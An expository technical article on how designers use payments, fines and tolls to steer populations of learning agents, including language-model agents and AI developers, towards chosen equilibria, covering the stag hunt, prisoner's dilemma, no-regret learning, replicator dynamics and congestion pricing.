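# Steering populations of learning AI agents and developers with incentive schemes

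## The designer, the agents and how agents learn

An incentive scheme is a rule that adds rewards or penalties to what agents earn, based on what an observer can see them do. Examples include a tax on pollution and a bonus for delivering on time. In AI, the agents may be learning software, such as pricing algorithms or language models that bid and bargain for their users, or the companies that compete to build such systems. The designer is whoever sets the scheme, and is also called a mediator, a principal, a planner or a regulator, depending on the field.

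The designer can change the payoffs from actions but cannot choose the actions. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) describes the most limited kind of designer, an interested party who cannot redesign the interaction, forbid a strategy, compel anyone to act or take money from anyone. This party can only promise payments for outcomes that it observes, and must rely on the agents to believe the promise. Real regulators have more tools, most importantly fines, but a fine also changes a payoff and leaves the choice to the agent. The agents then adapt to the new payoffs and to each other's adaptation, and they adapt again if the designer revises the scheme. A scheme that would produce good behaviour from the agents as they are today may therefore produce different behaviour once they have adapted to it.

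### Two games

In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. An action is dominant if it is a player's best choice whatever the others do. Two small games show how these ideas can affect a designer's problem in different ways. The table gives one player's payoffs, and the partner faces the same payoffs.

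| Own action | Partner plays Stag / cooperates | Partner plays Hare / defects |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt: Stag | 1 | 0 |
| Stag hunt: Hare | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: Defect | 3 | 1 |

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each earns 1 if both play Stag, a hunter who plays Hare earns 0.6 whatever the other does, and a lone stag hunter earns nothing. Both playing Stag and both playing Hare are therefore equilibria, and neither action is dominant. Both hunters do better in the Stag equilibrium, but Hare is safer. Against a partner equally likely to play either action, Hare earns 0.6 on average and Stag earns 0.5, which makes Hare the risk-dominant action.

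In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defection is therefore dominant, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and both players get 1 when they could have had 2 by cooperating. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same payoffs in *CoopEval*, a benchmark of cooperation among language models, and point out that cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2. A game like this, in which agents who each pursue their own interest end up with an outcome that is worse for all of them, is called a social dilemma.

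Researchers differ on whether to call the stag hunt a dilemma. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006) counts it as one, since individual reasoning can lead to mutual defection there too, whereas Tewolde and colleagues classify it separately as a coordination problem. The narrower usage is more useful for thinking about incentives because the stag hunt already has an equilibrium that everybody would choose, while the prisoner's dilemma does not.

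### Learning from experience

Suppose an agent plays the same game many times and adjusts its strategy in the light of what it has earned. Theorists measure how well it learns by its regret, which is the gap between what the best single action would have earned over T rounds, against the same moves by the others, and what the agent did earn:

Regret(T) = max over a of Σ v(a, t) − Σ v(a(t), t)

In the formula, a(t) is the action the agent took in round t, v(a, t) is the payoff action a would have given in that round, and both sums run from round 1 to round T. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) includes any payments from the designer to the agents in v. A no-regret learner is an agent whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that regret per round approaches zero or turns negative. For instance, if regret equals the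 square root of T, it is 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round.

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating earns exactly 1 less than defecting in the same round, whatever the partner does. An agent's regret therefore equals the number of rounds in which it cooperated, so the share of rounds in which a no-regret learner cooperates must shrink to zero. The no-regret condition rules out much less in the stag hunt. Two agents who always hunt hare have no regret, because Stag would have earned them nothing against a partner who hunts hare. Zhang and colleagues trace learning agents in a version of the stag hunt from four starting points. The agents reach the better equilibrium only from the point close to it, and end in the worse one from the other three.

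The counterpart in AI is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The match is loose, because vanishing regret is a proven property of particular algorithms, and a large neural network does not acquire it merely by training on rewards. Still, the two kinds of learning seem to push behavior in a similar direction. According to Tewolde and colleagues, earlier work on multi-agent learning found that independent learners in one-shot social dilemmas tend to end up defecting.

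### Copying what pays

A population can also adapt without any of its members working anything out, if strategies that earn more attract more imitators. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, starts from a simple procedure. Everyone plays a game against a random opponent. Chance then picks one individual and a second to serve as its model, and if the model has just earned more, the individual copies its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. In a population large enough for luck to average out, the share x that uses strategy A follows the replicator equation, apart from a constant that only sets the unit of time:

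dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f(A) − f(B))

The terms f(A) and f(B) are the average payoffs of the two strategies. The factor x(1 − x) appears because copying has an effect only when the two individuals use different strategies.

With the payoffs above, cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma always earn 1 less than defectors on average, so their share shrinks from any starting point. In the stag hunt, a Stag player meets another with probability x and so earns x on average, while a Hare player earns 0.6. The equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)(x − 0.6). Stag spreads until everyone plays it if its share starts above 60%, and dies out if it starts below. A designer may therefore need to pay only until the population has crossed this tipping point.

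Many models use a noisier rule of imitation, the Fermi rule. In *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025), for example, an agent with payoff f(A) adopts the strategy of another with payoff f(B) with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(f(B) − f(A))))

The parameter β, the intensity of selection, sets how strongly agents respond to differences in earnings. For example, a Hare player earning 0.6 who looks at a Stag player earning 1 copies that player with probability 0.5 when β is 0, about 0.6 when β is 1, and 0.98 when β is 10. At any finite β, agents sometimes copy a strategy that earns less.

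Papers disagree on how this rule relates to the replicator equation. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) equates the two when the intensity β is exactly 1. That seems too simple, because Fontanari shows that a nonlinear rule such as Fermi's does not yield the replicator equation, and Traulsen and colleagues recover it only as an approximation when β is far below 1. For a large population with two strategies, the two rules differ mostly in speed. As long as agents compare average earnings, the better-paid strategy grows under either rule, and the stag hunt tips at 60% under both.

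Small populations behave less predictably. In the population of 20 that Traulsen and colleagues analysed, chance can carry the group across the tipping point in either direction, though less often as β rises. Unless individuals occasionally try strategies at random, a finite population also ends up with everyone using the same strategy, and imitation alone cannot change that. Researchers therefore use replicator equations for very large populations, and probability models and simulation for finite ones, as Han (2022) describes in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*.

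In AI, imitation most naturally means users replacing one model with another. Tewolde and colleagues start with six language models in equal shares and run the replicator dynamics for 1,000 steps to represent users moving to whichever model performs better. The models themselves stay fixed while their shares change. Companies can also imitate one another. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, models a population of 100 development teams that copy each other's choice between safe and unsafe development in a race to build AI. There are far fewer than 100 companies at the frontier, so chance should matter more among them than in such a model.

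### Anticipating the others

A company that considers cutting its safety tests may care less about what has worked so far than about how its rivals will respond. Regret doesn't account for those responses, because it holds the other agents' moves fixed. It counts an extra payoff of 1 for every defection an agent passed up, even if that defection would have ended the partner's cooperation.

Players who look ahead can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that two players cooperate until one of them defects, after which both defect forever, and that another round follows each one with probability δ. Continuing to cooperate then has an expected total payoff of 2/(1 − δ), while defecting now has one of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good once δ reaches 0.5. Tewolde and colleagues set δ at 0.8 in their experiments. They also prove more generally that, if another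 round is likely enough, repetition can sustain any combination of actions that all players prefer to an equilibrium of the one-shot game. Permanent defection also remains an equilibrium, so foresight makes more outcomes possible but does not determine which one occurs.

Agents differ in how far they anticipate their opponents' behavior. In fictitious play, an agent estimates how often its opponent chooses each action and plays the best reply. In what psychologists call influence play, the agent also allows for the opponent's reaction to its own move. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that agents eventually play close to an equilibrium of the repeated game if they forecast their opponents' actions from observed play and learn to respond well to those forecasts. The paper also argues that language models with reasoning abilities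 can meet these conditions.

### Language models that read the history

Whether they meet them has to be tested. In most experiments, a language-model agent receives the record of earlier rounds as text in its prompt, while its parameters stay fixed. The agent may use the record as a learner would, or hardly use it at all.

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) reports almost no change in how far LLM bidders' bids deviated as they repeated an auction. Over 15 rounds of a first-price auction, the deviation measure averaged 0.2523 in the first five rounds and 0.2524 in the last five. Second-price auctions showed no significant change either.

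Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, got more encouraging results with GPT-4 and other models of that period. Across six standard two-player games and a hundred random games with three or four players, regret mostly grew more slowly than the number of rounds, and often more slowly than under textbook algorithms. They then tested GPT-4 in a simple environment that adapted to its choices. Each round, GPT-4 stated its probabilities for two actions, and the environment assigned a loss of 10 to the action it favoured and 0 to the other. Here they could no longer rule out regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. An agent faces a milder version of this problem when its opponents or its designer react to it. Park and colleagues expressly decline to say whether language models are no-regret learners.

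The wording of the prompt can change which theory of learning best fits a model's choices. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models play 150 rounds as an employee who works or shirks, against an algorithm that chose whether to inspect. They then compared how well different theories of learning fitted the choices. For Gemini 2.0 Flash with an ordinary prompt, no learning theory beat a baseline without any learning. When the prompt had the same model predict its opponent's move first, influence play fitted best. GPT-5 fitted influence play without being told to make that prediction. For DeepSeek under the ordinary prompt, reinforcement learning fitted best but still described the behaviour badly, since the agents worked in 1.4% of rounds and simulations from the fitted theory worked in 66%. *The Effect of State Representation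 on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) instead varies the record of play given to agents, including whether they see past payoffs or past regret and what they see of the others' actions.

A theorem about no-regret learners or imitators therefore doesn't automatically apply to language models that are given the game's history. GPT-5's results suggest that newer models may come closer to real anticipation, but a designer would have to check this for the specific model and prompt. Agents that don't change their behavior within a game can still adapt outside it, when a company retrains the model or users switch to another.

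### Reaching, staying and paying

An incentive scheme should be judged on whether the population reaches the target outcome (the behaviour the designer wants), whether it stays there, and how much this costs. Zhang and colleagues include the first and last of these in their definition of steering, which requires average play to approach the target equilibrium and the average payment per round to fall towards zero. Without a limit on payments, steering would be trivial because the designer could simply pay agents enough to behave as desired.

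Bringing a population to a desired behavior doesn't guarantee that it will stay there, especially once the payments end. Suppose a designer pays an imitating population until 70% play Stag, then stops. Under the replicator equation, the share playing Stag keeps rising. If the game were the prisoner's dilemma and 70% were cooperating, that share would start to fall as soon as the payments stopped.

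The designer's cost is its realised payment, which excludes anything it offers for behaviour that does not occur. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the least a designer must pay to make a target dominant is the sum, over all players, of the most that each could gain by deviating from it alone. In the prisoner's dilemma each player gains 1 by defecting on a cooperator, so mutual cooperation costs 2 every time the pair plays. In the stag hunt nobody gains by switching to hare when their partner hunts stag. The designer can promise 0.6 to anyone left hunting stag alone, which makes Stag at least as good as Hare whatever the partner does, and it pays nothing as long as both hunt stag.

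## Payments that lead learning agents to a chosen equilibrium

The promise of 0.6 to a lone stag hunter is an example of k-implementation, a method that Monderer and Tennenholtz published in 2004, where k is the amount the designer ends up paying. In their example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent alone on the fast one earns 6 and an agent alone on the slow one earns 4, but sharing a provider halves each agent's earnings, to 3 or 2. To get agent 1 onto the fast provider and agent 2 onto the slow one, the designer promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast provider, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. Depending on agent 2's choice, agent 1 now earns 13 or 6 on the fast provider, compared with 4 or 2 on the slow one, so the fast provider is dominant for agent 1. The slow provider becomes dominant for agent 2 in the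 same way. The agents therefore choose different providers, and the designer pays nothing because neither promise's condition is met.

Free offers of this kind exist only for equilibria, because in any other outcome at least one agent would gain by deviating, and the designer has to match that gain. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025) shows that in some games even the average payment has to stay above a fixed level when the target is not an equilibrium.

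The method assumes that agents avoid any action that another action always matches and sometimes beats, but learning agents may not. With the promise of 0.6, Stag and Hare earn the same against a partner who hunts hare, so two agents who always hunt hare still have no regret. An agent that reasoned about dominance would switch to Stag, but a no-regret learner could keep hunting hare.

### The steering problem

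Zhang and colleagues presented a payment scheme for learning agents at the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation in 2024. In their model, n agents play the same game for T rounds, with payoffs between 0 and 1. The designer knows the game and picks one of its equilibria as the target. In the basic version, the target assigns each agent a single action. All the designer knows about how the agents learn is that each agent's regret is at most R(T), a bound that grows more slowly than T. In each round, the designer sets a non-negative payment for every combination of actions, the agents choose their actions, and the designer observes them and pays.

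Steering succeeds if the average payment to each agent and the "directness gap", which measures how far average play has been from the target equilibrium, both fall to zero. The gap is the sum, over all possible outcomes of the game, of the absolute difference between the share of rounds in which an outcome occurred and its share under the target equilibrium. If the target is a single outcome and the agents miss it in 10% of rounds, that outcome falls short of its target share by 0.1 and the other outcomes together exceed theirs by 0.1, so the gap is 0.2.

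### The payment rule

For games in which each agent moves once, the rule is short. An agent that plays its target action receives a small bonus, α, plus 1 if at least one other agent has deviated from the target. An agent that plays anything else receives nothing. In the stag hunt, with both hunting stag as the target and α = 0.1, one agent's earnings become:

| | Partner plays Stag | Partner plays Hare |
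|---|---|---|
| Stag: payoff from the game | 1 | 0 |
| Stag: payment | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Stag: total | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Hare: total | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Stag now earns 1.1 against either action and Hare earns 0.6, so a learner moves towards Stag whatever its partner does. Once both hunt stag, the designer pays each of them only 0.1. The designer still offers 1.1 to a lone stag hunter, but doesn't have to pay it while both hunt stag.

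The payment of 1 protects an agent from the others' deviations, and it is large enough because no payoff in the game exceeds 1. The bonus breaks ties. If a hare were worth 1 instead of 0.6, both hunting stag would still be an equilibrium, but with the payment of 1 alone the two actions would earn the same, so the agents could hunt hare forever without regret.

### Why learners follow the payments

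The proof that this works starts by showing that, in any single round, an agent's target action earns at least α more than any other action. If all the other agents play their target actions, the agent's own target action is already a best reply, because the target is an equilibrium, and the bonus puts it ahead by at least α. If another agent deviates, the payment alone gives the agent at least 1 + α for playing its target action, while any other action earns at most 1.

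It follows that each round in which the agent plays something else adds at least α to its regret. Zhang and colleagues measure regret after dividing by the largest amount an agent could earn in a round, payments included. That amount is at most 3, so regret in actual payoffs can reach 3R(T), and an agent can miss its target action in at most 3R(T)/α rounds. The theorem rounds this up to 4R(T)/α. With n agents, the share of rounds in which anyone deviates is then at most

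4nR(T)/(αT) = ε/α, where ε = 4nR(T)/T

The directness gap is twice that share, so it is at most 2ε/α. An agent's average payment is at most α for the bonus, plus ε/α for the rounds in which someone else deviated. A larger bonus shortens learning but costs more in every later round. Setting α = √ε balances these effects and keeps both the directness gap and the average payment to at most 2√ε.

Suppose there are two agents and R(T) is the square root of T, which is the order of regret that standard algorithms achieve. Then ε = 8/√T. For one million rounds, the designer sets a bonus of about 0.09 and the bound is about 0.18, so the agents miss the target in at most 9% of rounds. For one hundred million rounds, the bonus is about 0.03 and the bound about 0.06. The bound shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. The total paid to each agent can still grow,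 as its upper limit rises from 179,000 in the first case to 5.7 million in the second.

These figures cover every game of this type, including those in which the target action only ties with its alternatives. The stag hunt is easier because, with the payment of 1 and no bonus, Stag already beats Hare by 0.4 in every round. By the same argument, each agent hunts hare in at most 5,000 of a million rounds, which caps the average payment at 0.005 and the directness gap at 0.02. A designer who knows that agents would do strictly worse by deviating alone from the target can therefore steer them with much smaller payments than the general theorem suggests.

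Penalties also help. *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021) had earlier studied a designer who can lower payoffs as well as raise them, and can therefore also choose targets that are not equilibria. The designer leaves the target outcome's payoffs unchanged, so no bonus is needed, and changes the others so that deviating is always worse by a fixed margin. With standard learners, both the share of rounds that miss the target and the average cost fall as T^(−1/2). This version requires the target payoffs to lie strictly inside the range the designer can assign, so that there is room to make deviations worse. Ma, Wu and Zhu also point out that an attacker could use the same method to push agents into an outcome that benefits only the attacker.

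### Why a fixed total budget fails

Zhang and colleagues prove that a designer cannot steer every no-regret learner with a fixed sum spent during the learning phase. They use a simple coordination game, but the argument also works in the stag hunt.

Suppose a designer has a total of 1,000 to spend on payments to two agents. For the first million rounds, the agents play an arbitrary equilibrium of the game with that round's payments included. After that, both hunt hare whenever doing so is an equilibrium of the game with payments. The designer can stop this from being an equilibrium only by offering one agent more than 0.6 for hunting stag alone. Whenever it does, that agent hunts stag, the other hunts hare, and the designer must pay the amount it offered.

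The budget runs out after at most 1,666 such rounds. In every other round the agents play an equilibrium, so only these exceptions can add regret. They begin after a million rounds, when a regret cap of 2√T already allows for 2,000 of them. The agents therefore count as no-regret learners, yet after the first million rounds they hunt hare together in all but at most 1,666.

Real software is unlikely to behave like this, and the agents' strategy depends on the size of the budget. The result limits what a designer can guarantee when it knows only that the agents' regret is small. If the designer knows how the population learns, a fixed sum can be enough. The imitators in the previous section, for example, need payments only until 60% of them hunt stag.

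### When the designer sees only the path of play

Many interactions, such as bargaining and poker, have several moves. A strategy then specifies what an agent would do in every situation that might arise, but most of those situations don't arise in any one round. It therefore matters how much of a strategy the designer can observe.

Suppose first that the party making the payments sees the full strategies. Monderer and Tennenholtz consider this realistic for an administrator who runs users' programs and can read their code. Zhang and colleagues then give each agent a small bonus for following the target, and a top-up that brings its earnings to what they would have been if all the others had followed the target. A further term keeps the payment from going negative. No payment exceeds 3, and the bounds again fall as T^(−1/4).

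A designer who sees only the moves that agents actually make faces a harder problem, and in some games no fixed limit on the payment per round is high enough to steer them. The paper constructs such a game from the stag hunt, with 20 hunters. In 20 out of 21 rounds, one randomly chosen hunter acts alone and earns 0.5 from Hare or nothing from Stag. In the remaining round, the hunters move in turn, starting from a random one. The first to choose Hare ends the round with nothing for anyone, and if all 20 choose Stag, each earns 1. A hunter whose turn comes cannot tell which of these situations it is in. Everyone choosing Stag and everyone choosing Hare are both equilibria, but each hunter averages 1/21 per round in the first, twice as much as in the second.

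If everyone is choosing Hare, the designer must offer a hunter more than 0.5/21 per round on average to draw it towards Stag. The designer could pay the hunter for choosing Stag when acting alone, but the hunter acts alone just as often after everyone has switched, so the payments would never fade. The designer's only other chance to pay is when the group moves, this hunter goes first and chooses Stag, and the next one chooses Hare. That can happen in only one round out of 420, so the payment would have to exceed 10. A designer who can pay at most 5 per round therefore fails, and for any higher limit, the same happens in a game with enough hunters. If the designer could see the full strategies, it could pay the hunter acting alone only while the others still planned to choose Hare.

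Steering becomes possible again if the payment limit can grow with the number of rounds, T. Each agent receives a small bonus when everyone keeps to the target. If anyone deviates, those who kept to it receive a large payment P, which grows as T^(1/8). The directness gap still falls as T^(−1/4), but the bound on average payments falls only as T^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds.

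### Advice for mixed equilibria

Sometimes the best equilibrium is mixed, meaning that agents choose at random with particular probabilities. Zhang and colleagues give an example with two agents who each earn 1 if they choose the same action, A or B, and lose 1 if they choose differently. A third party, who makes no choice, loses 10 whenever they match. The equilibrium with the highest total payoff for all three is for each agent to flip a fair coin, so that they match only half the time.

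Payments alone cannot hold the agents at the target. Suppose the two agents always play an equilibrium of the game with payments, choosing one without randomness if it exists. They will match unless the designer intervenes. A mismatch becomes an equilibrium only if the designer pays each agent at least 2 for it. To rule out every equilibrium without randomness, the designer must offer a payment of more than 2 for each kind of mismatch. In every case, either the agents match more often than the target allows or the designer keeps paying.

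The designer can solve this by flipping the coins and privately recommending an action to each agent. Following the recommendation is then one definite strategy, so the designer can make it the target and use payments as before. Monderer and Tennenholtz had already devised the one-round version, in which an agent that obeys receives a large payment if another agent disobeys, and no one is paid if everyone obeys. The recommendations can also depend on each other, as long as no agent would gain by disobeying while the rest obey. Game theorists call such a plan a correlated equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues extend the approach to games with several moves and to a broad class of equilibria called Bayes-correlated equilibria.

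Advice also lets a designer start without knowing which equilibrium is best. The designer scores each possible plan of recommendations by its own objective, minus a penalty proportional to what agents could gain by disobeying. With a heavy enough penalty, the plan with the best guaranteed score is the best equilibrium. The designer runs a no-regret algorithm of its own to search for that plan, and pays the agents for obedience while it searches. When R(T) is of order √T, the slowest-falling bound in each setting shrinks at these rates:

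| What the designer sees | Target fixed in advance | Target found during play |
|---|---|---|
| Full strategies, or games with one move per agent | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/6) |
| Only the path of play, in games with several moves | T^(−1/8) | left open |

*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) reports an algorithm for the case left open that doesn't require the designer to know the agents' payoffs. The directness gap falls as T^(−1/4) and average payments fall as T^(−1/8), ignoring logarithmic factors. These rates match those for a fixed target, but the agents have to satisfy a stronger condition. The designer labels each round, and every agent must learn separately under each label and have little regret within each one. Software written for the purpose could do that, but the theorem would not cover an agent that pools its experience across rounds with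 different labels.

### Experiments

Zhang and colleagues first tested payments on the stag hunt with two agents that used multiplicative weights, an algorithm that gradually shifts probability towards the actions that would have earned more. With payments, the agents reached the better equilibrium from starting points that had led them to the worse one without payments.

Their main experiments used four small games with several moves:

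- a three-player version of Kuhn poker, a simplified card game
- Sheriff, in which a smuggler can offer bribes to avoid an inspection
- Battleship on a two-by-two grid, with two shots per player
- a ridesharing game, in which two drivers compete for passengers on a road map

The agents learned with CFR+, an algorithm from computer poker that reduces regret at each decision point. The researchers computed the best equilibrium beforehand. In three of the games, this was the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. In the poker game, where one player's gain is another's loss, it was the one with the highest payoff for the first player. The researchers let the agents learn without payments for ten iterations, then started the payment scheme for a designer who sees only the path of play. They repeated this for several types of equilibrium and for four sizes of the large payment P, each twice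 the one before.

In all the games, play moved towards the chosen equilibrium. In most cases the agents reached it exactly after a finite number of iterations, even though P stayed constant at 8 or less. Larger payments made the agents converge faster but cost more. The values in the theorem were too extreme to use, so the designer adjusted the bonus during play according to how far the agents still were from the target.

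The impossibility result concerns specially built games, so it is consistent with a constant P being enough in the experiments. The experiments suggest that ordinary games are much easier to steer than the worst case. They are weaker evidence about AI agents in use today, because every learner was a textbook algorithm of the kind the theorem covers and none was a neural network or a language model.

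### What the guarantee depends on

For games with one move per agent, the designer needs less information about payoffs than the set-up implies. The payment rule doesn't use individual payoffs and requires only that the target be an equilibrium and that no payoff exceed 1. Mistakes about either requirement can be expensive. For example, a designer might wrongly believe that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs divided by 3 to fit the range. With α = 0.1, cooperating with a cooperator earns 0.77 and defecting earns 1, so defecting is still better. Against a defector, cooperating now earns 1.1 and defecting earns 0.33. The agents can therefore settle with one defecting and the other cooperating, and the designer pays 1.1 in every round for an outcome it did not want.

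K-implementation works only if the agents believe the designer's promises. An agent that learns only from what it receives doesn't need to believe them, but it has to collect some payments before they can change its behaviour, so the designer needs the money at hand. With 100 agents, a single deviation entitles the other 99 to more than 1 each. One faulty agent that never learns would make the designer owe that amount every round, and the theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that every agent has small regret.

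The designer may have to pay even more when it sees only the path of play. For a game with ten possible endings, a billion rounds and R(T) = √T, the theorem sets the payment P at about 84 times the largest payoff. This guarantees a directness gap of about 0.01, but average payments could be as high as 1.9 times the largest payoff.

If the designer sometimes records actions incorrectly, the payments never fall to zero. Suppose both agents hunt stag, but the designer mistakes a stag hunter for a hare hunter 5% of the time. Each agent then receives the payment of 1 in about one round out of 20, because its partner seems to have deviated. Stag is still the better action, so the agents stay at the target, but the designer pays each of them about 0.05 per round forever, however small it makes the bonus.

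Agents that look ahead could exploit the scheme deliberately. If the stag hunt is changed so that hunting stag together earns 0.7 each, while a hare is still worth 0.6 and the bonus is still 0.1, two agents who follow the target each get 0.8 per round. If they take turns hunting hare instead, the stag hunter gets 1.1 and the hare hunter gets 0.6, so each agent averages 0.85. The designer's payments rise from 0.2 to 1.1 per round. Two agents who understand that the favour will be returned might keep this up, but no-regret learners would not, because whoever hunts hare could have earned 0.8 by hunting stag in the same round.

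Finally, the guarantee takes many rounds to become useful, and the game has to stay the same throughout. For two agents and R(T) = √T, the bound falls to 0.18 after one million rounds and to 0.01 after about 100 billion. With 100 agents, reaching 0.18 takes 2.5 billion rounds. Software that acts once a second completes a million rounds in under 12 days, but a company that revises its prices once a day would need more than 2,700 years. Actual convergence can be much faster than the bound guarantees, as it was in the experiments.

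## Which designed outcomes last, and when payments can stop

In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, the payments shrink over time but never end. A designer can stop paying entirely only if the target outcome is an equilibrium of the original game, because otherwise at least one agent gains by deviating from it once the payments stop.

### Paying until the population tips

In the stag hunt, payments can be temporary. Suppose that 10% of a large population of imitators hunt stag, and that a designer adds 0.7 to the payoff of every stag hunter. If x is the share hunting stag, Stag now earns x + 0.7 on average while Hare still earns 0.6, so the replicator equation becomes

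dx/dt = x(1 − x)(x + 0.1)

Stag spreads, and the designer can stop paying once x passes the tipping point of 0.6. Any subsidy above 0.6 works however few stag hunters there are at the start, but there must be some, because imitators cannot copy a strategy that nobody uses.

The total cost is finite, because the replicator equation, unlike the no-regret condition, determines how the population responds to payments. Payments total about 1.3 per member of the population while the share rises from 10% to 60%. A subsidy of 1.6 would cost less, about 0.95, because the population would reach 60% after 2 units of time instead of 7.3. A designer who instead lowers the subsidy as Stag spreads, so that Stag always earns exactly 0.1 more than Hare, pays about 2.6 over 26 units of time. The larger subsidy costs less in total because, under the replicator equation, imitators switch faster when the difference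 in earnings is larger. Under the Fermi rule, the chance of copying cannot exceed 1, so beyond some point a larger subsidy only costs more.

An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a population moves to that outcome. Stag's basin is every starting point with more than 60% of the population playing stag, and temporary payments work by bringing the population into it. In a small population, the designer should raise the share well above 60% before stopping payments, because chance can bring it back below.

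In the prisoner's dilemma without incentives, agents settle on cooperation only if all of them already cooperate. Each agent gains 1 by defecting, so the designer must pay every cooperator more than 1 per round for as long as the designer wants them to cooperate. With 100 cooperators, this costs more than 100 per round. A fine of more than 1 for defecting has the same effect and requires no payments, but the designer must keep it in force and monitor for defections. Temporary payments might be enough if agents look ahead and expect to meet again, because the threat of retaliation could sustain cooperation after the payments stop.

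### Rare mistakes after the payments stop

Even in the stag hunt, the population may not stay at the target forever. Hare is the risk-dominant action, so in a game like this it also has the larger basin, which covers all shares of stag hunters below 60%. Accidents are therefore more likely to move the population from Stag to Hare than from Hare to Stag.

Suppose that in every round each agent plays whatever would have been best against the whole population's last round, but plays the other action by mistake with probability 10%. A group that hunts stag switches to Hare only if more than 40% of its members make the mistake in the same round. A group that hunts hare switches to Stag only if more than 60% do. The average waiting times are:

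| Agents | Mistakes that end Stag | Average wait (rounds) | Mistakes that end Hare | Average wait (rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 231 | 8 | 293,000 |
| 24 | 10 | 19,200 | 15 | 1.85 billion |
| 48 | 20 | 97 million | 29 | 60 quadrillion |

Twelve agents would therefore spend less than 0.1% of rounds in the Stag equilibrium over the long run, even if a designer had started them there. With 48 agents the long-run prediction is the same, but the first switch would happen only after 97 million rounds on average.

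Sandholm (2005) recounts in *Pigouvian Pricing and Stochastic Evolutionary Implementation* that Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) and Young (1993) proved that rare mistakes favour the risk-dominant equilibrium in symmetric games of this kind. Sandholm adds that the time to reach that equilibrium can grow exponentially with population size, which makes such long-run predictions doubtful for large groups.

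The wait can be much shorter if agents interact only with their neighbours. Suppose agents stand in a ring and each hunts with its two neighbours. A stag hunter between a stag hunter and a hare hunter earns 0.5 on average and would earn 0.6 from Hare. If two adjacent agents switch to Hare by mistake, the switch can therefore spread from neighbour to neighbour around the whole ring, whatever its size. Two adjacent agents who switch to Stag in a ring of hare hunters also earn 0.5 each, so they switch back.

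A designer can guard against agents' mistakes by continuing to pay. A permanent subsidy of 0.2 for hunting stag moves the tipping point from 60% to 40% and makes Stag risk-dominant. A group of 12 agents then takes an average of 293,000 rounds to abandon Stag, up from 231. Paying only after the group abandons Stag is much cheaper, if the designer notices quickly and the agents respond to the offer at once. One round of paying 0.7 to each stag hunter brings the group back, and since an unsubsidized group abandons Stag about once in 231 rounds, the cost is roughly 0.003 per agent per round instead of 0.2.

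### Charging agents for the harm they cause

Many worthwhile targets are not equilibria, so the scheme has to be permanent. In a standard example from road traffic, every driver chooses between a wide road, which always takes 1 hour, and a narrow road, which takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it. The narrow road is never slower, so everyone ends up on it and the average delay is 1 hour. If half the drivers took the wide road, those on the narrow road would need only half an hour and the average delay would be 0.75 hours. But every driver on the wide road could then save half an hour by switching.

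*Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing* (Sandholm, 2002) proposes charging drivers for the delay they currently cause others. The toll on a road is the number of its users multiplied by the extra delay one more user causes each of them. This is zero on the wide road. On the narrow road it is x, measured in hours of delay, so delay and toll together come to 2x. Drivers leave the narrow road when 2x is above 1 and join it when 2x is below 1, so the share using it settles at 1/2.

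The toll works because it gives each driver an incentive to reduce total delay. Total delay is x² + (1 − x), which changes at the rate 2x − 1 as drivers move to the narrow road. This rate is exactly the narrow road's delay plus toll, minus the other road's, so total delay falls whenever drivers move to the road where that sum is lower for them. Game theorists call a function that tracks every agent's incentives in this way a potential function, and a game that has one a potential game. The toll makes total welfare (here, minus the total delay) the potential function, so drivers acting in their own interest also move towards the social optimum.

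This argument does not depend on exactly how drivers learn. Sandholm proves that the population reaches the efficient outcome from any starting point if behaviour changes smoothly, growth in the use of routes is positively correlated with their payoffs, and the population stops changing only at an equilibrium. The replicator equation fails the last condition because drivers learn by imitation, so a route that nobody uses stays unused. The population still reaches the efficient outcome under this equation if every route has some drivers at the start.

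The designer cannot remove the toll when traffic reaches the target. Without the toll, the narrow road would take half an hour and the wide road an hour, so drivers would return to the narrow road. But once the designer has seen where traffic settles, a fixed toll of 1/2 is enough to keep it there.

Drivers are better off only once they get the toll money back. At the target, the narrow road takes half an hour and has a toll of 1/2, so drivers on either road still bear a total cost of 1. Sharing the revenue equally gives each driver 0.25 and reduces the cost to 0.75. Sandholm also shows that a designer can combine tolls and subsidies so that they cancel out when the number of trips is fixed. Here, the designer would charge drivers 0.25 on the narrow road and pay them 0.25 on the wide one.

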